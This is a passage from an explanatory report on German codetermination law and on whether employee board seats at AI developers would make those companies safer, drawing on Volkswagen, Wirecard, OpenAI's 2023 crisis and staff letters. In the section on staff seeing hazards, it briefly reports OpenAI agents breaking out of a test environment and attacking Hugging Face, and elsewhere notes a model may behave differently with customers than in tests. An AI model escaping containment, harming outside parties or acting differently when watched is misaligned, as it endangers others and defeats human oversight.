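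Researchers who study parity usually compare companies just above 2,000 employees, where employees hold half the seats, with companies just below, where they hold a third. This is a weaker design because companies can influence how many people they employ, and those near the line may cross it repeatedly. It also cannot show what happens when employees go from no seats to half.

Research on employee seats has produced mixed results. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid reported in 2004 that companies with parity boards traded at a 31% discount to companies where employees held a third of the seats. Opponents of codetermination like to cite this figure most. A lower share price can mean that a company is worse run, but it can also mean that some of the gains go to employees instead of shareholders.

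Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found evidence of such a transfer in 2018. During industry slumps, skilled employees of parity companies were less likely to lose their jobs than those elsewhere. In return they earned about 3.3% less, which the economists interpret as an insurance premium.

The coal and steel law of 1951 gave employees the strongest rights, and Jan Svejnar estimated in 1981 that it raised average wages in those industries by 6%. He compared whole industries, so other changes in coal and steel in those years could have distorted his estimate. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *Codetermination and Power in the Workplace*, conclude that there is still little causal evidence on arrangements that seriously limit the employer's discretion.

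### Counting 63 studies

The broadest recent survey, Scholz and Armeli's *Ökonomische Effekte der Unternehmensmitbestimmung* (2026), collected 384 publications on codetermination and identified 63 that calculate its effects. Of these, 21 found positive effects, 12 found negative effects, nine found both, and 21 found neither. Parity is covered by 54 of the studies and one-third participation by 47, so many cover both.

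Böckler Impuls' *Besser mit Mitbestimmung* (2026) gives separate results for three groups of outcomes. The last two rows of the table come from adding and subtracting, assuming each study belongs to only one group.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Neutral or mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and investment | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Productivity and profitability | 15 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Stock market valuation | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
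| Everything else | 34 | 6 | 22 | 6 |
| All | 63 | 21 | 30 | 12 |

Studies of codetermination report mostly positive results for innovation and mostly negative results for share prices. Both can be true if shareholders do not receive the benefits of the investment in innovation. The remaining 34 studies have equal numbers of positive and negative findings. Any research on topics such as auditing or sustainability would mostly be in this group.

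Only about a fifth of the studies find that codetermination is harmful, so the count is enough to refute the claim that research has shown harm. It doesn't measure the size of the effects, since a study that finds a 1% gain counts as much as one that finds a 31% loss. A comparison of a few dozen listed companies also counts as much as the 1994 experiment. Many of the studies probably use the same large listed companies, so the 21 positive results are probably not independent.

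Studies can also be hard to classify. The 1994 experiment found a positive effect on capital and no effect on wages or profits, so it could reasonably be counted as neutral, positive or both.

The Hans Böckler Foundation, which published the review and the summary, describes itself as the German Trade Union Confederation's organisation for codetermination, research and scholarships. Scholz and Armeli work at its institute. In the summary, the foundation is more sceptical of the bad results on share prices than of the good ones on innovation. It argues that market value depends on many other things, such as the industry and profit growth. That is true, but productivity and patents also depend on many other things.

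The institute's director, Daniel Hay, finds it hard to understand why so many companies avoid codetermination if it helps them. Owners may be prejudiced against it. They may instead be acting in their own interest, if they value control or if the benefits go mainly to employees and the company's long-term growth. Studies of average performance cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Employee seats and digital technology

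The study closest to the technology industry appeared in October 2026. Marc Steffen Rapp of the University of Marburg and Michael Wolff of the University of Göttingen led it, and the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's institute funded it. According to the foundation's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* (2026), codetermined companies made faster and more successful progress with digital technology than comparable companies without employee seats.

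The researchers studied 252 companies from the Frankfurt stock exchange's most strictly regulated segment between 2010 and 2020, 111 of which had employees on their boards. Because German companies without employee seats are mostly smaller, the researchers paired each of the 252 with a company elsewhere in Europe that had no codetermination and was similar in size, industry and range of businesses.

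They then combined four indicators into a single score:

- digital technologies and patents
- the share of revenue from digital products and services
- whether the management board included a chief digital officer
- the company's digital skills

The codetermined companies averaged 0.13 on this score, a statistically significant advantage. It was greatest in companies with many lines of business or widely spread ownership.

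Matching is a sensible method, but it only removes differences that the researchers measured. A German company and the French or Swedish company it is matched with also differ in their tax systems, training of engineers and works councils, any of which could explain why the German companies are ahead. The causal claim is therefore weaker than in the 1994 study, where both groups were German and the law determined which group each company was in.

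For an AI developer, the finding weakens the argument that employee representatives will resist new technology, but it does not show whether they make that technology safer. A company that rushed out a badly tested chatbot could score well on all four indicators, and the data end before the current generation of AI systems.

### Risk, working conditions and the environment

Some research examines how employee members might restrain a company. In a 2018 paper, Chen Lin, Thomas Schmid and Yuhai Xuan used the 2,000-employee threshold to study borrowing. They found that parity companies carried more debt, and attributed this to the interests employees share with banks. Both receive fixed payments and lose a great deal if the company fails, but gain little from a risky bet that pays off. Banks therefore lent on better terms to companies where employees had more influence.

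This suggests that employee members favour caution when the company's survival is at stake. They would therefore be useful opponents of an AI release that might bankrupt the developer, but concern for the company's survival would not give them the same reason to oppose a profitable release that harms only outsiders.

The 1994 comparison provides very little evidence on the same question. In the 2019 draft, Jäger and colleagues found that companies with employee seats paid slightly less interest relative to their debt, which could reflect safer projects, but the difference was not statistically significant.

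The best evidence on how employee representation affects staff health and safety comes from Finland. Since 1991, employees of Finnish companies with at least 150 staff have had a right to representation on the board or a similar body. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared companies above and below that size before and after the law, and found at most small improvements in health, job security and satisfaction. The small effect is discouraging because employee representatives should know and care most about workplace health, although the Finnish law is weaker than the German ones.

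In 2019 Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols examined social responsibility in large listed German companies, using an index of the strength of each company's codetermination. Companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to make concrete commitments, such as targets for cutting emissions, but no more likely to make symbolic ones, such as joining the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative for businesses. The study shows a correlation, and a company that sets an emissions target may not meet it. Even so, this is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that employee board members will care about people outside the company.

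Interviews and surveys help explain why the measured effects are small. Jäger and colleagues report that boards aim for consensus and rarely hold contested votes. In Sweden, more than 90% of directors said employee members strongly influenced decisions about working conditions, but another part of the same research found them almost entirely inactive in strategy discussions. Fewer than 5% of Finnish representatives said they influenced strategy, production, outsourcing or investment. One said that managers had usually decided before a matter reached the board.

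These surveys come from countries where employees have fewer seats than on a German parity board, and German members who have union advisers may be more assertive. But a model release resembles the decisions that employee members influence least, because it is technical and urgent, and managers will have settled most of it long before the meeting.

### Volkswagen: ten employee seats and a hidden device

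On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Researchers estimated in 2017 that the extra pollution from the cars sold in Germany would cause about 1,200 premature deaths in Europe.

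Few German workforces have had more power than Volkswagen's. Employee members hold ten of the twenty seats on the supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, which holds a fifth of the shareholder votes, appoints two more members, who often share the employees' wish to keep jobs in the region. Together, the two groups have twelve of the board's twenty votes. A special law also requires a two-thirds majority of the board to build or move a factory, so the employee members can block such a decision alone.

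"The Bug at Volkswagen" (2015), by Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen, argues that this arrangement left nobody to supervise the managers. In its account, the employees and the state wanted jobs, the Porsche and Piëch families wanted to keep control, and the managers could satisfy all of them by making the company bigger. Independent shareholders had little say. In 2014 Volkswagen employed almost 600,000 people to build about as many cars as Toyota did with roughly 340,000, although Volkswagen made more of its own parts.

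Events five months before the scandal fit this account. The chair, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The three employee representatives on the board's six-member steering committee joined Lower Saxony's prime minister and Wolfgang Porsche in backing Winterkorn. Piëch resigned, and his deputy Berthold Huber, a former head of the union IG Metall, led the board until October, including when the scandal broke.

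Huber was an employee representative at Siemens in 2004 when he told a newspaper that codetermination opposes short-term shareholder interests and serves the company's long-term security. Jäger and colleagues quote him to illustrate why employee members might favour investment. The Volkswagen scandal shows that preferring long-term growth does not make a board member good at detecting wrongdoing. The diesel fraud itself supported a long-term plan to sell more cars in America.

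Volkswagen had corrupted its employee representatives before the diesel scandal. Klaus Volkert, the head of the works council and a member of the supervisory board, received secret bonuses worth almost €2 million and pleasure trips at company expense. A court sentenced him to prison in 2008. The case shows how managers can buy the goodwill of people who are supposed to supervise them, although it has no known connection to the diesel software.

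There is little evidence that employee seats caused the fraud or made it worse. No court has found that the employee members knew about the software, and the shareholder members did not stop it either. Fiat Chrysler had a single board without employee members, and its US company pleaded guilty in 2022 to American criminal charges over diesel emissions. Daimler, with a parity board, paid about $1.5 billion in 2020 to settle similar claims without admitting wrongdoing. Clean diesel engines were expensive and the official tests were easy to cheat, so manufacturers with very different boards had the same incentive to do so.

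Volkswagen is much stronger evidence that employee seats do not ensure that a board learns of a dangerous secret. Some employees knew about the cheating on diesel emissions tests. German newspapers reported that the supplier Bosch had warned the company in 2007 that using the software to cheat was illegal, and that a technician had warned his superiors in 2011. These warnings apparently never reached the employee representatives on the board. They could have demanded a report on diesel emissions at any time, but they would have needed a reason to ask for one.

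Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads in 2013 and published the results in 2014, and Californian and federal regulators followed up. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an independent laboratory that tests the released model, which may behave differently with customers than in the company's own tests. A parity board can commission such a test, but only if somebody suspects that the internal results are wrong and a majority agrees.

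### Wirecard: no employee seats at all

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, entered Germany's leading share index in 2018. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. The victims were mainly shareholders and lenders, but also included several thousand employees.

None of the six members of Wirecard's supervisory board in 2019 represented employees. The group had more than 5,000 staff by then, but most worked abroad. Those in its German subsidiaries did not count towards the 500-employee threshold, because Wirecard had given up its control agreements. They would have counted under the 1976 Act, but the group apparently had fewer than 2,000 employees in Germany.

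| | Volkswagen | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|
| Employee members | 10 of 20 | 0 of 6 |
| What managers or staff hid | Software that cheated emissions tests | Revenue and cash that did not exist |
| Who suffered most | People who breathed the exhaust, car buyers, shareholders | Shareholders, lenders, employees |
| Who exposed it | University researchers and US regulators | A company lawyer in Singapore and the *Financial Times* |

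Advocates of codetermination can cite Wirecard as a clear example of how easily a company can avoid employee seats on its board. The managers who benefited from a weak board could structure the group so that the law did not require a stronger one.

It is hard to know whether employee members of Wirecard's supervisory board would have found the fraud. They would have held a third of the six seats, or two. They could have demanded reports on the partner companies in Asia that supposedly earned much of the profit, and a refusal would have been a warning. They would also have owed nothing to Markus Braun, the chief executive and largest shareholder.

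But the people with the best information could not have elected employee representatives. Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer who learned of suspicious transactions in 2018 and later gave documents to the *Financial Times*, had no vote because he worked in Singapore. Employees in Munich processed real payments, and many were as shocked by the collapse as investors were.

Wirecard's supervisory board did order a special audit from the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019. KPMG reported the following April that it could not verify the disputed business. By then the Financial Times had been publishing its allegations for more than a year. An employee member might have pressed for the audit earlier, or might have believed the managers, as the financial regulator did when it banned bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

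Parliament responded in 2021 by strengthening audit committees in large listed companies. It did not change the rule on subsidiaries' staff that had helped keep employees off Wirecard's board.

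## Would employee members use their seats for AI safety?

Volkswagen's employee members held half the seats on the supervisory board and apparently never heard about the diesel software. Supporters of employee seats at AI developers can answer that a car maker is a poor comparison. Many AI researchers worry about the technology they build, and some have said so publicly at a cost to themselves. The hope that such people would make a board more careful rests on five claims:

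1. Staff see hazards before owners do.
2. Staff would elect people who understand those hazards.
3. Those people would put safety above their pay, their shares and their colleagues' jobs.
4. A seat gives them enough power to act.
5. German law reaches the companies that matter.

Employee seats are a reliable check only if all five conditions are true. If some are only partly true, employee members might still prevent an occasional mistake. Most of the evidence about AI staff consists of letters and resignations at American companies where employees have no board seats, so how they would vote on a board is a guess.

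### Do staff see hazards before owners do?

An engineer who runs a safety test sees the result the same afternoon, while a fund that owns a tenth of the company may hear about it at the next board meeting, in a version managers prepared. Support staff may read the first complaints from fraud victims weeks before anyone writes a report about them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in an open letter on the right to warn the public that, without effective government oversight, staff are "among the few people who can hold" these companies "accountable to the public", The Hill reported. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. OpenAI had recently dissolved one of its best-known safety teams, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

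The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They asked companies to drop contracts that forbid criticism over risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation, but they did not ask for seats on the board.

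A seat could still serve the same purpose. Jäger and colleagues find that employee board members mainly help managers learn more about the company's operations and staff learn more about its finances and strategy. An engineer who mentions a failed test to an employee member gives that member a reason to demand a report. German lawyers disagree about how far supervisory board members may question staff without going through the managers, but that matters less if staff come forward themselves.

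The claim is weaker where the owners run the laboratory. Before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders held between 3.6% and 3.7% of its main class of shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders include the chief executive, the chief science officer and the head of research into what happens inside the models, so they could learn of a failed test as soon as most employees. Staff know much more than outside investors and the directors those investors choose, so an employee member would add most to a board made up mostly of fund managers.

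Staff can also learn of a hazard late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). An employee member who relied on colleagues would probably have known no earlier than the managers. As AI systems do more work without supervision, engineers may less often be there to notice a hazard first.

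### Whom would the staff elect?

All of a company's employees in Germany can vote for the employee members of its supervisory board, and in a company that sells its models, most of these employees are not researchers. If the research team works in London, it has no vote.

The 1976 Act makes it possible to calculate how much support researchers would need to win a seat. Suppose an AI developer has 2,300 employees in Germany and six employee seats. Two go to union representatives and one to an executive, which leaves three for ordinary employees. If staff submit more than one list of candidates for these three seats, the lists share them in proportion to their votes. Election officials divide each list's votes by one, two and three, and each of the three highest results gives its list a seat.

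In this example, all 500 researchers vote for a research list and the other 1,800 employees vote for a general one:

| List | Votes ÷ 1 | Votes ÷ 2 | Votes ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 500 | 250 | 167 |
| General | 1,800 | 900 | 600 |

The three highest results all belong to the general list, so the researchers win no seats. They would need more than a quarter of the votes, or at least 576, to be sure of one. A smaller company under the 2004 Act may have only one employee seat, which goes to the candidate with the most votes, so a researcher there would need support from other departments.

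That support is quite possible. Sales staff may well trust a colleague who can explain why a model failed a test, and some share the researchers' worries. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that AI staff published in July 2026, include a recruiter, a network engineer and an account executive who sells to the public sector. Some hazards also aren't technical. A lawyer or support manager can understand why criminals would want a tool that copies voices, and can ask a specialist about the details. A union could probably also give one of its seats to an outside expert on AI testing, who would not depend on the company for a job.

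But the issue that worries the most voters usually decides an election. If a company plans to cut jobs, its employees have good reason to elect someone who has negotiated redundancy terms before, even if a rival candidate knows far more about AI. Works councils, which deal with such matters every day, can also nominate candidates.

German unions' demands on AI also mostly concern job security, training, limits on monitoring and a say for works councils when an employer introduces the technology. The German Trade Union Confederation set out its position in 2020 under the heading of "good work". The services union ver.di went further that year with ethical guidelines addressed partly to developers, but AI models' effects on people outside the company have never been unions' main concern. Jäger and colleagues similarly trace codetermination laws to labour movements that wanted to supplement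 collective bargaining.

Shareholder members may know no more about AI than employee members do. The Stock Corporation Act requires large listed companies to have experts in accounting and auditing on the supervisory board, and calls for the members as a group to know the company's industry. It does not require any member to be able to judge a safety test, so even one employee member with that skill could improve the board a great deal. Employees could elect such a member, but nothing in the law makes that likely.

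### The staff who brought back Sam Altman

In the best-known case of AI staff intervening in a board's affairs, the directors lost. In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and it did not answer to investors. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board.

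Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that around 500 employees, including several executives, signed the first version of a protest letter, and that the number had passed 700 by Monday afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest shareholder, which had just hired him to run a new AI research unit. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Ten days after the dismissal, Altman was back at work with the employees who had threatened to leave, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, and OpenAI had a new board.

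Sceptics see this as proof that staff will put their own financial interests first. OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. On this view, employees who cared most about the mission would have backed the directors, whose job was to protect it.

The evidence does not quite support that. The directors never showed the staff a safety problem that would have justified the dismissal. According to The Guardian, the signatories accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", so some of them may have believed they were defending the mission. A public letter is also hard to refuse when nearly all your colleagues have signed it. Employees elect supervisory board members by secret ballot, so someone with doubts could vote differently.

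The OpenAI crisis is better evidence for a narrower point, that directors who act for a mission need the staff to believe them. Employees who can all get other jobs can undo a decision within days by threatening to leave. Employee members would very probably have opposed Altman's dismissal, and on a German parity board they could have delayed it for some weeks. A delay might have served everyone better, because the directors would have had to give the employee members their reasons before the vote, and those members could have told the directors how the staff would react.

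### What the letters and resignations cost

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 1,171 signatories, and the number soon passed 1,200.

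This is the clearest sign that concern about safety goes beyond a few dissidents. But most employees did not sign. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of staff on LinkedIn on 28 July:

| Employer | Staff | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
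| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. The Google signatures include people from other parts of the company, so the figure for DeepMind alone is probably lower. Staff who did not sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it. Still, 97% of OpenAI's employees signed to bring back their chief executive, while only about 3% signed to ask for a way to slow AI down. The company was much smaller in 2023, however, and its future was at stake that weekend.

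The signatories did not have to defy their employers either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes supportive statements from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Some staff nevertheless saw a risk in signing. On the day of the launch, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

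The request also placed little burden on the companies. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. They disagreed about what should follow. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, while his colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping.

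The reasoning behind the letter could even lead an employee member to vote for a risky release. The signatories argued that competition punishes any company that slows down alone. Suppose an employee member of a German AI developer's supervisory board agrees, and a rival is about to release a similar model. The board controls only its own company, so blocking the release would lose the company customers without making the world noticeably safer. A member who sincerely worries about AI might therefore approve the release and lobby the government for common rules instead.

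The letter on military AI was a harder test because the employees who signed it were speaking against business that their own companies apparently wanted. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on military uses while their employers were reportedly negotiating an arrangement with the US government that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. An employee member would have to do something similar when managers propose a profitable but dangerous product.

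A few people have done much more than sign a statement. Jan Leike, who co-led the safety team that OpenAI dissolved, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take them. In September 2026 NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months earlier, had resigned before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone.

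People like these would make determined board members. But employees who resign in protest lose their vote in the next election, and an employee member who leaves the company loses the seat. If the most worried employees leave for campaigning or for competitors, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic, those who remain to vote are less worried on average. A supervisory board seat might keep a few of the most worried at the company by giving them a way to act on their concerns without quitting, but there is no evidence yet on whether it would.

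### What the shares are worth

AI companies give their staff much of their pay in shares and share options. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a proposal for giving workers and the public more control over AI companies, describes these employees as mission-driven and well placed to keep AI development responsible. But it warns that staff cannot be relied on to act in the public interest when a small elite stands to earn large financial rewards.

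Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 showed how large those rewards can be. The company had about 5,300 employees, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* puts their combined stake at about $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. That is an average of roughly $44 million per employee. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gives a similar figure at the offer price and more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price.

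Averages are misleading here because the earliest employees own far more than recent ones. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million each, as many as 2,800 held more than $10 million, and about 600 held more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra made a more cautious estimate, counting only vested shares and assuming a lower company value, and found that about 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million. Both estimates come from models because the company's filing does not disclose what each person owns.

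OpenAI is not yet listed, but it regularly lets employees sell their shares. In August 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares in an earlier round and $1.5 billion in 2024.

If an employee member of an AI company's board owned the average Anthropic stake, and postponing a model by three months cut the share price by 5%, the postponement would cost that member about $2.2 million. The colleagues who voted for the member would each lose a similar amount, so the member would need unusual courage to explain the decision to them.

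Options also weaken the caution that employees on fixed wages share with banks, especially among recent hires. Suppose someone joined Anthropic shortly before the listing with options to buy shares at $80. At the offer price, the employee would gain $3 by exercising each option. If a risky model raised the share price by half, the gain would be $44.50, and if the model ruined the company, the employee would lose only the $3. An early employee who can buy at $2.91, the average exercise price of Anthropic's options, has much more to lose and is in nearly the same position as a shareholder.

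Wealth can also make people more independent. An engineer who has sold $5 million of shares can risk annoying the managers. Anthropic let everyone except the founders sell up to 10% of their shares on the day of the listing, and will let them sell another 35% after the annual results come out. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. Donors also have a reason to want a high share price, but they may find it easier to accept a lower one because they do not plan to keep the money.

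Very few people in Germany hold stakes like these. German start-ups often grant virtual shares, which entitle staff to a payment if the company is sold or goes public. The sums are usually much smaller, but delaying a model could still scare off the buyer whose purchase would trigger the payment. For most staff, keeping their job matters more. Jäger and colleagues report that employee board members often defer to the shareholders' side because workers benefit when the company does well. They may gain influence in a downturn, when they help to negotiate cuts in wages or hours that prevent layoffs. If an AI developer were running out of money and wanted to release an unsafe model, the employee members' interest in protecting jobs would conflict directly with safety.

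Union officials on the board have the least to gain from a release, though they still care about their members' jobs. They normally hold no shares in the company, and the unions require them to pass on a large part of their board fees, mainly to the Hans Böckler Foundation. They are also usually the board members furthest from the laboratory, so they may know the least about why a delay is needed.

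### Power and reach

By law, employee members can demand a report on a failed test and a meeting to discuss it, but they cannot stop a release if the shareholder members stay united. A seat can still help, because many bad decisions do not have united support. A reluctant shareholder member who hears the test results from a colleague may change sides, and the managers may withdraw a plan to avoid the argument.

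German codetermination law also doesn't cover most of the companies that matter for AI safety. The leading developers train their models abroad, and most of the best-known German AI companies are too small or became SEs early. The law does cover companies such as SAP, Siemens and Deutsche Telekom, where employee members can at least question how managers use other developers' models.

### A trust instead of an election

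Anthropic uses its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission. One share entitles the trust to appoint a majority of the directors, while another gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters, according to Financial Express and Mint. The trustees have two clear advantages over employee members: they have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they do not lose money if the share price falls, and they do not need the staff's votes to keep their positions. But trustees work outside the company and may not hear about a failed test until a manager tells them, whereas an employee member may hear about it from colleagues. A trust's power can also depend on the people inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a body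 for good governance more than for AI safety. OpenAI's directors in 2023 also had a mission to protect and no need to please investors, but their attempt to dismiss the chief executive failed because the staff did not trust them. Employee members on the same board could therefore help a mission trust by telling it what the staff know and how they would respond before it dismissed a popular chief executive.

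## Adding employee seats by choice

An AI company that the codetermination laws do not cover can still give its employees a say on the board. Such an arrangement is hard to make permanent because the owners can withdraw most versions of it. How easily they can do so depends mainly on the company's legal form.

### What German law allows

An AG has the least freedom to add employee seats. Section 23(5) of the Stock Corporation Act lets the articles depart from the Act only where the Act expressly permits it, and section 96(1) extends that rule to the codetermination laws. The articles therefore cannot create employee seats at an AG with 300 employees, or raise the employees' share of seats from a third to half at an AG with 1,000.

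Shareholders can reach much the same result by electing employees to their own seats. Rieble (2006) explains in *Tarifautonomie und Unternehmensmitbestimmung* that the 1937 Act barred employees from the supervisory board, and that Parliament later dropped the ban so that shareholders could elect them. The Federal Court of Justice upheld such an election in July 1975. On a board of twelve with four employee seats, shareholders could elect employees to two of their own eight seats, which would give employees half the board.

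The two extra members would legally represent the shareholders. The staff could neither elect nor remove them, which Rieble considers a betrayal of the idea of participation. The company could hold a staff ballot and ask the shareholders to elect the winners, but the shareholders would not have to follow the result.

Shareholders could also sign a contract with a union, promising to vote for its candidates. Many company lawyers think this evades the fixed rules on the board. The 1975 judgment left the question open because the shareholders in that case had made no such promise. Rieble accepts the contract only if the shareholders can end it in time for each board election.

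Lawyers also disagree about vetoes. If employees hold a third of the seats on a board of twelve, a rule requiring three quarters of the votes for the board's consent would let the four employee members block a model release. Rieble rejects such rules because a company must be able to act, and because the shareholders' meeting, which could override a refusal, meets too rarely to settle everyday conflicts. His objection is weaker for the release of a major AI model, which is not an everyday matter.

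Section 101(2) allows a firmer arrangement, in which an AG's articles entitle a particular shareholder to appoint up to a third of the shareholders' members on the supervisory board. If a staff-run association held a share with this right, it could appoint a board member itself, and the other shareholders could not remove the right without the association's consent.

An SE has more freedom to add employee seats because the company and its employees can negotiate. Under section 21 of the SE Participation Act, their agreement can grant board seats that no law requires. It can give employees a third of the seats once the German workforce passes 500, which would undo the freezing effect. It can also give a vote to staff outside the EU, such as engineers in London. Article 12(4) of the SE Regulation forbids articles of association that conflict with the agreement, so shareholders cannot remove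 the seats by amending the articles.

Bachmann, Baums and colleagues (2009), in *Entwurf einer Regelung zur Mitbestimmungsvereinbarung sowie zur Größe des mitbestimmten Aufsichtsrats*, proposed giving AGs and GmbHs a similar freedom. The seven law professors pointed out that such companies could already negotiate by merging a foreign subsidiary into themselves. Under their draft, an agreement could have set which decisions need the board's consent, the employees' share of committee seats and the employee members' right to training. It could also have cut the number of employee seats, even to zero. The draft covered only companies with more than 2,000 employees, and parliament did not adopt it.

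A GmbH below the thresholds has the most freedom. Under section 52 of the GmbH Act, the owners can decide in the articles who elects the members of a voluntary board and what it may block.

| Arrangement | Main provision | What the owners need to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee elected to a shareholder seat in an AG | Stock Corporation Act, sections 101 and 103 | A simple majority at the next election, or normally three quarters of the votes cast to remove the member earlier |
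| Contract to vote for a union's candidates | General contract law | Notice before the next board election, on Rieble's view |
| Member appointed by a staff association with a special share in an AG | Stock Corporation Act, section 101(2) | The association's consent |
| Seats agreed in an SE | SE Participation Act, section 21 | The employee side's consent, or the end of the agreement's term |
| Seat on a voluntary GmbH board | GmbH Act, sections 52 and 53 | Three quarters of the votes cast, unless the articles require more |

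In 2006 Rieble found that voluntary extra seats were rare and occurred mostly at publicly owned companies, such as energy suppliers and hospitals, or at privatized ones. He suspected that unions had used their influence during the privatizations to win these seats. Owners seem to give up seats when they need the staff's cooperation. AI researchers have similar leverage because they are hard to replace, but OpenAI's staff used theirs in 2023 to bring back the chief executive rather than to seek board seats.

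### Two American proposals

The Collective Intelligence Project addressed *Shared Code* to the companies that train and deploy the most capable models. *Shared Code* argues that technology companies have a poor record of dealing with the harm they cause others, and that venture-funded start-ups tend to drift from their missions towards profit. It therefore recommends changes that a company can begin at once, including staff committees with a say in decisions that managers now make alone. These committees would include support and quality-assurance staff as well as leading engineers.

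The proposal's template for employee voting power is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. According to the proposal, Ginkgo's employees can be expected to gain control of the board over time. German AGs have been able to issue shares with up to ten votes since December 2023. But votes attached to shares give the most power to the employees with the largest stakes, who lose the most money if the company postpones an AI model. Electing an employee representative by one vote per person avoids that problem, although the representative may still own shares.

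The proposal also suggests a council of experts and members of the public, which could have its own board seat, and juries of specialists to judge how serious a worrying test result is. These people would not depend on the company for their careers, but they would know less than its staff about what happens inside it.

The American debate about employee board seats has mostly concerned wages. In 2018 Senator Tammy Baldwin introduced a bill to let employees elect at least a third of the directors of listed companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced one to let them elect 40% at companies with revenue above $1 billion. In *Lifting Labor's Voice*, Strine, Kovvali and Williams (2022) also want workers to get a fairer share of corporate profits, but doubt that board seats alone would achieve this. They argue that board seats in Germany complete a system that also includes works councils,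 stronger unions and a duty on all directors to consider employees, little of which exists in the United States.

They would therefore prepare the ground first:

- Large companies would have to respect the interests of everyone they affect.
- They and their institutional investors would have to publish more about their treatment of workers and the environment.
- The board committee that sets executives' pay would become responsible for the whole workforce.
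- That committee could set up works councils.
- Congress would strengthen the right to join a union and allow bargaining across whole industries.
- Institutional investors would have to act in the interests of the people whose savings they manage.

If Congress were ready to require board seats sooner, they would enact these measures at the same time.

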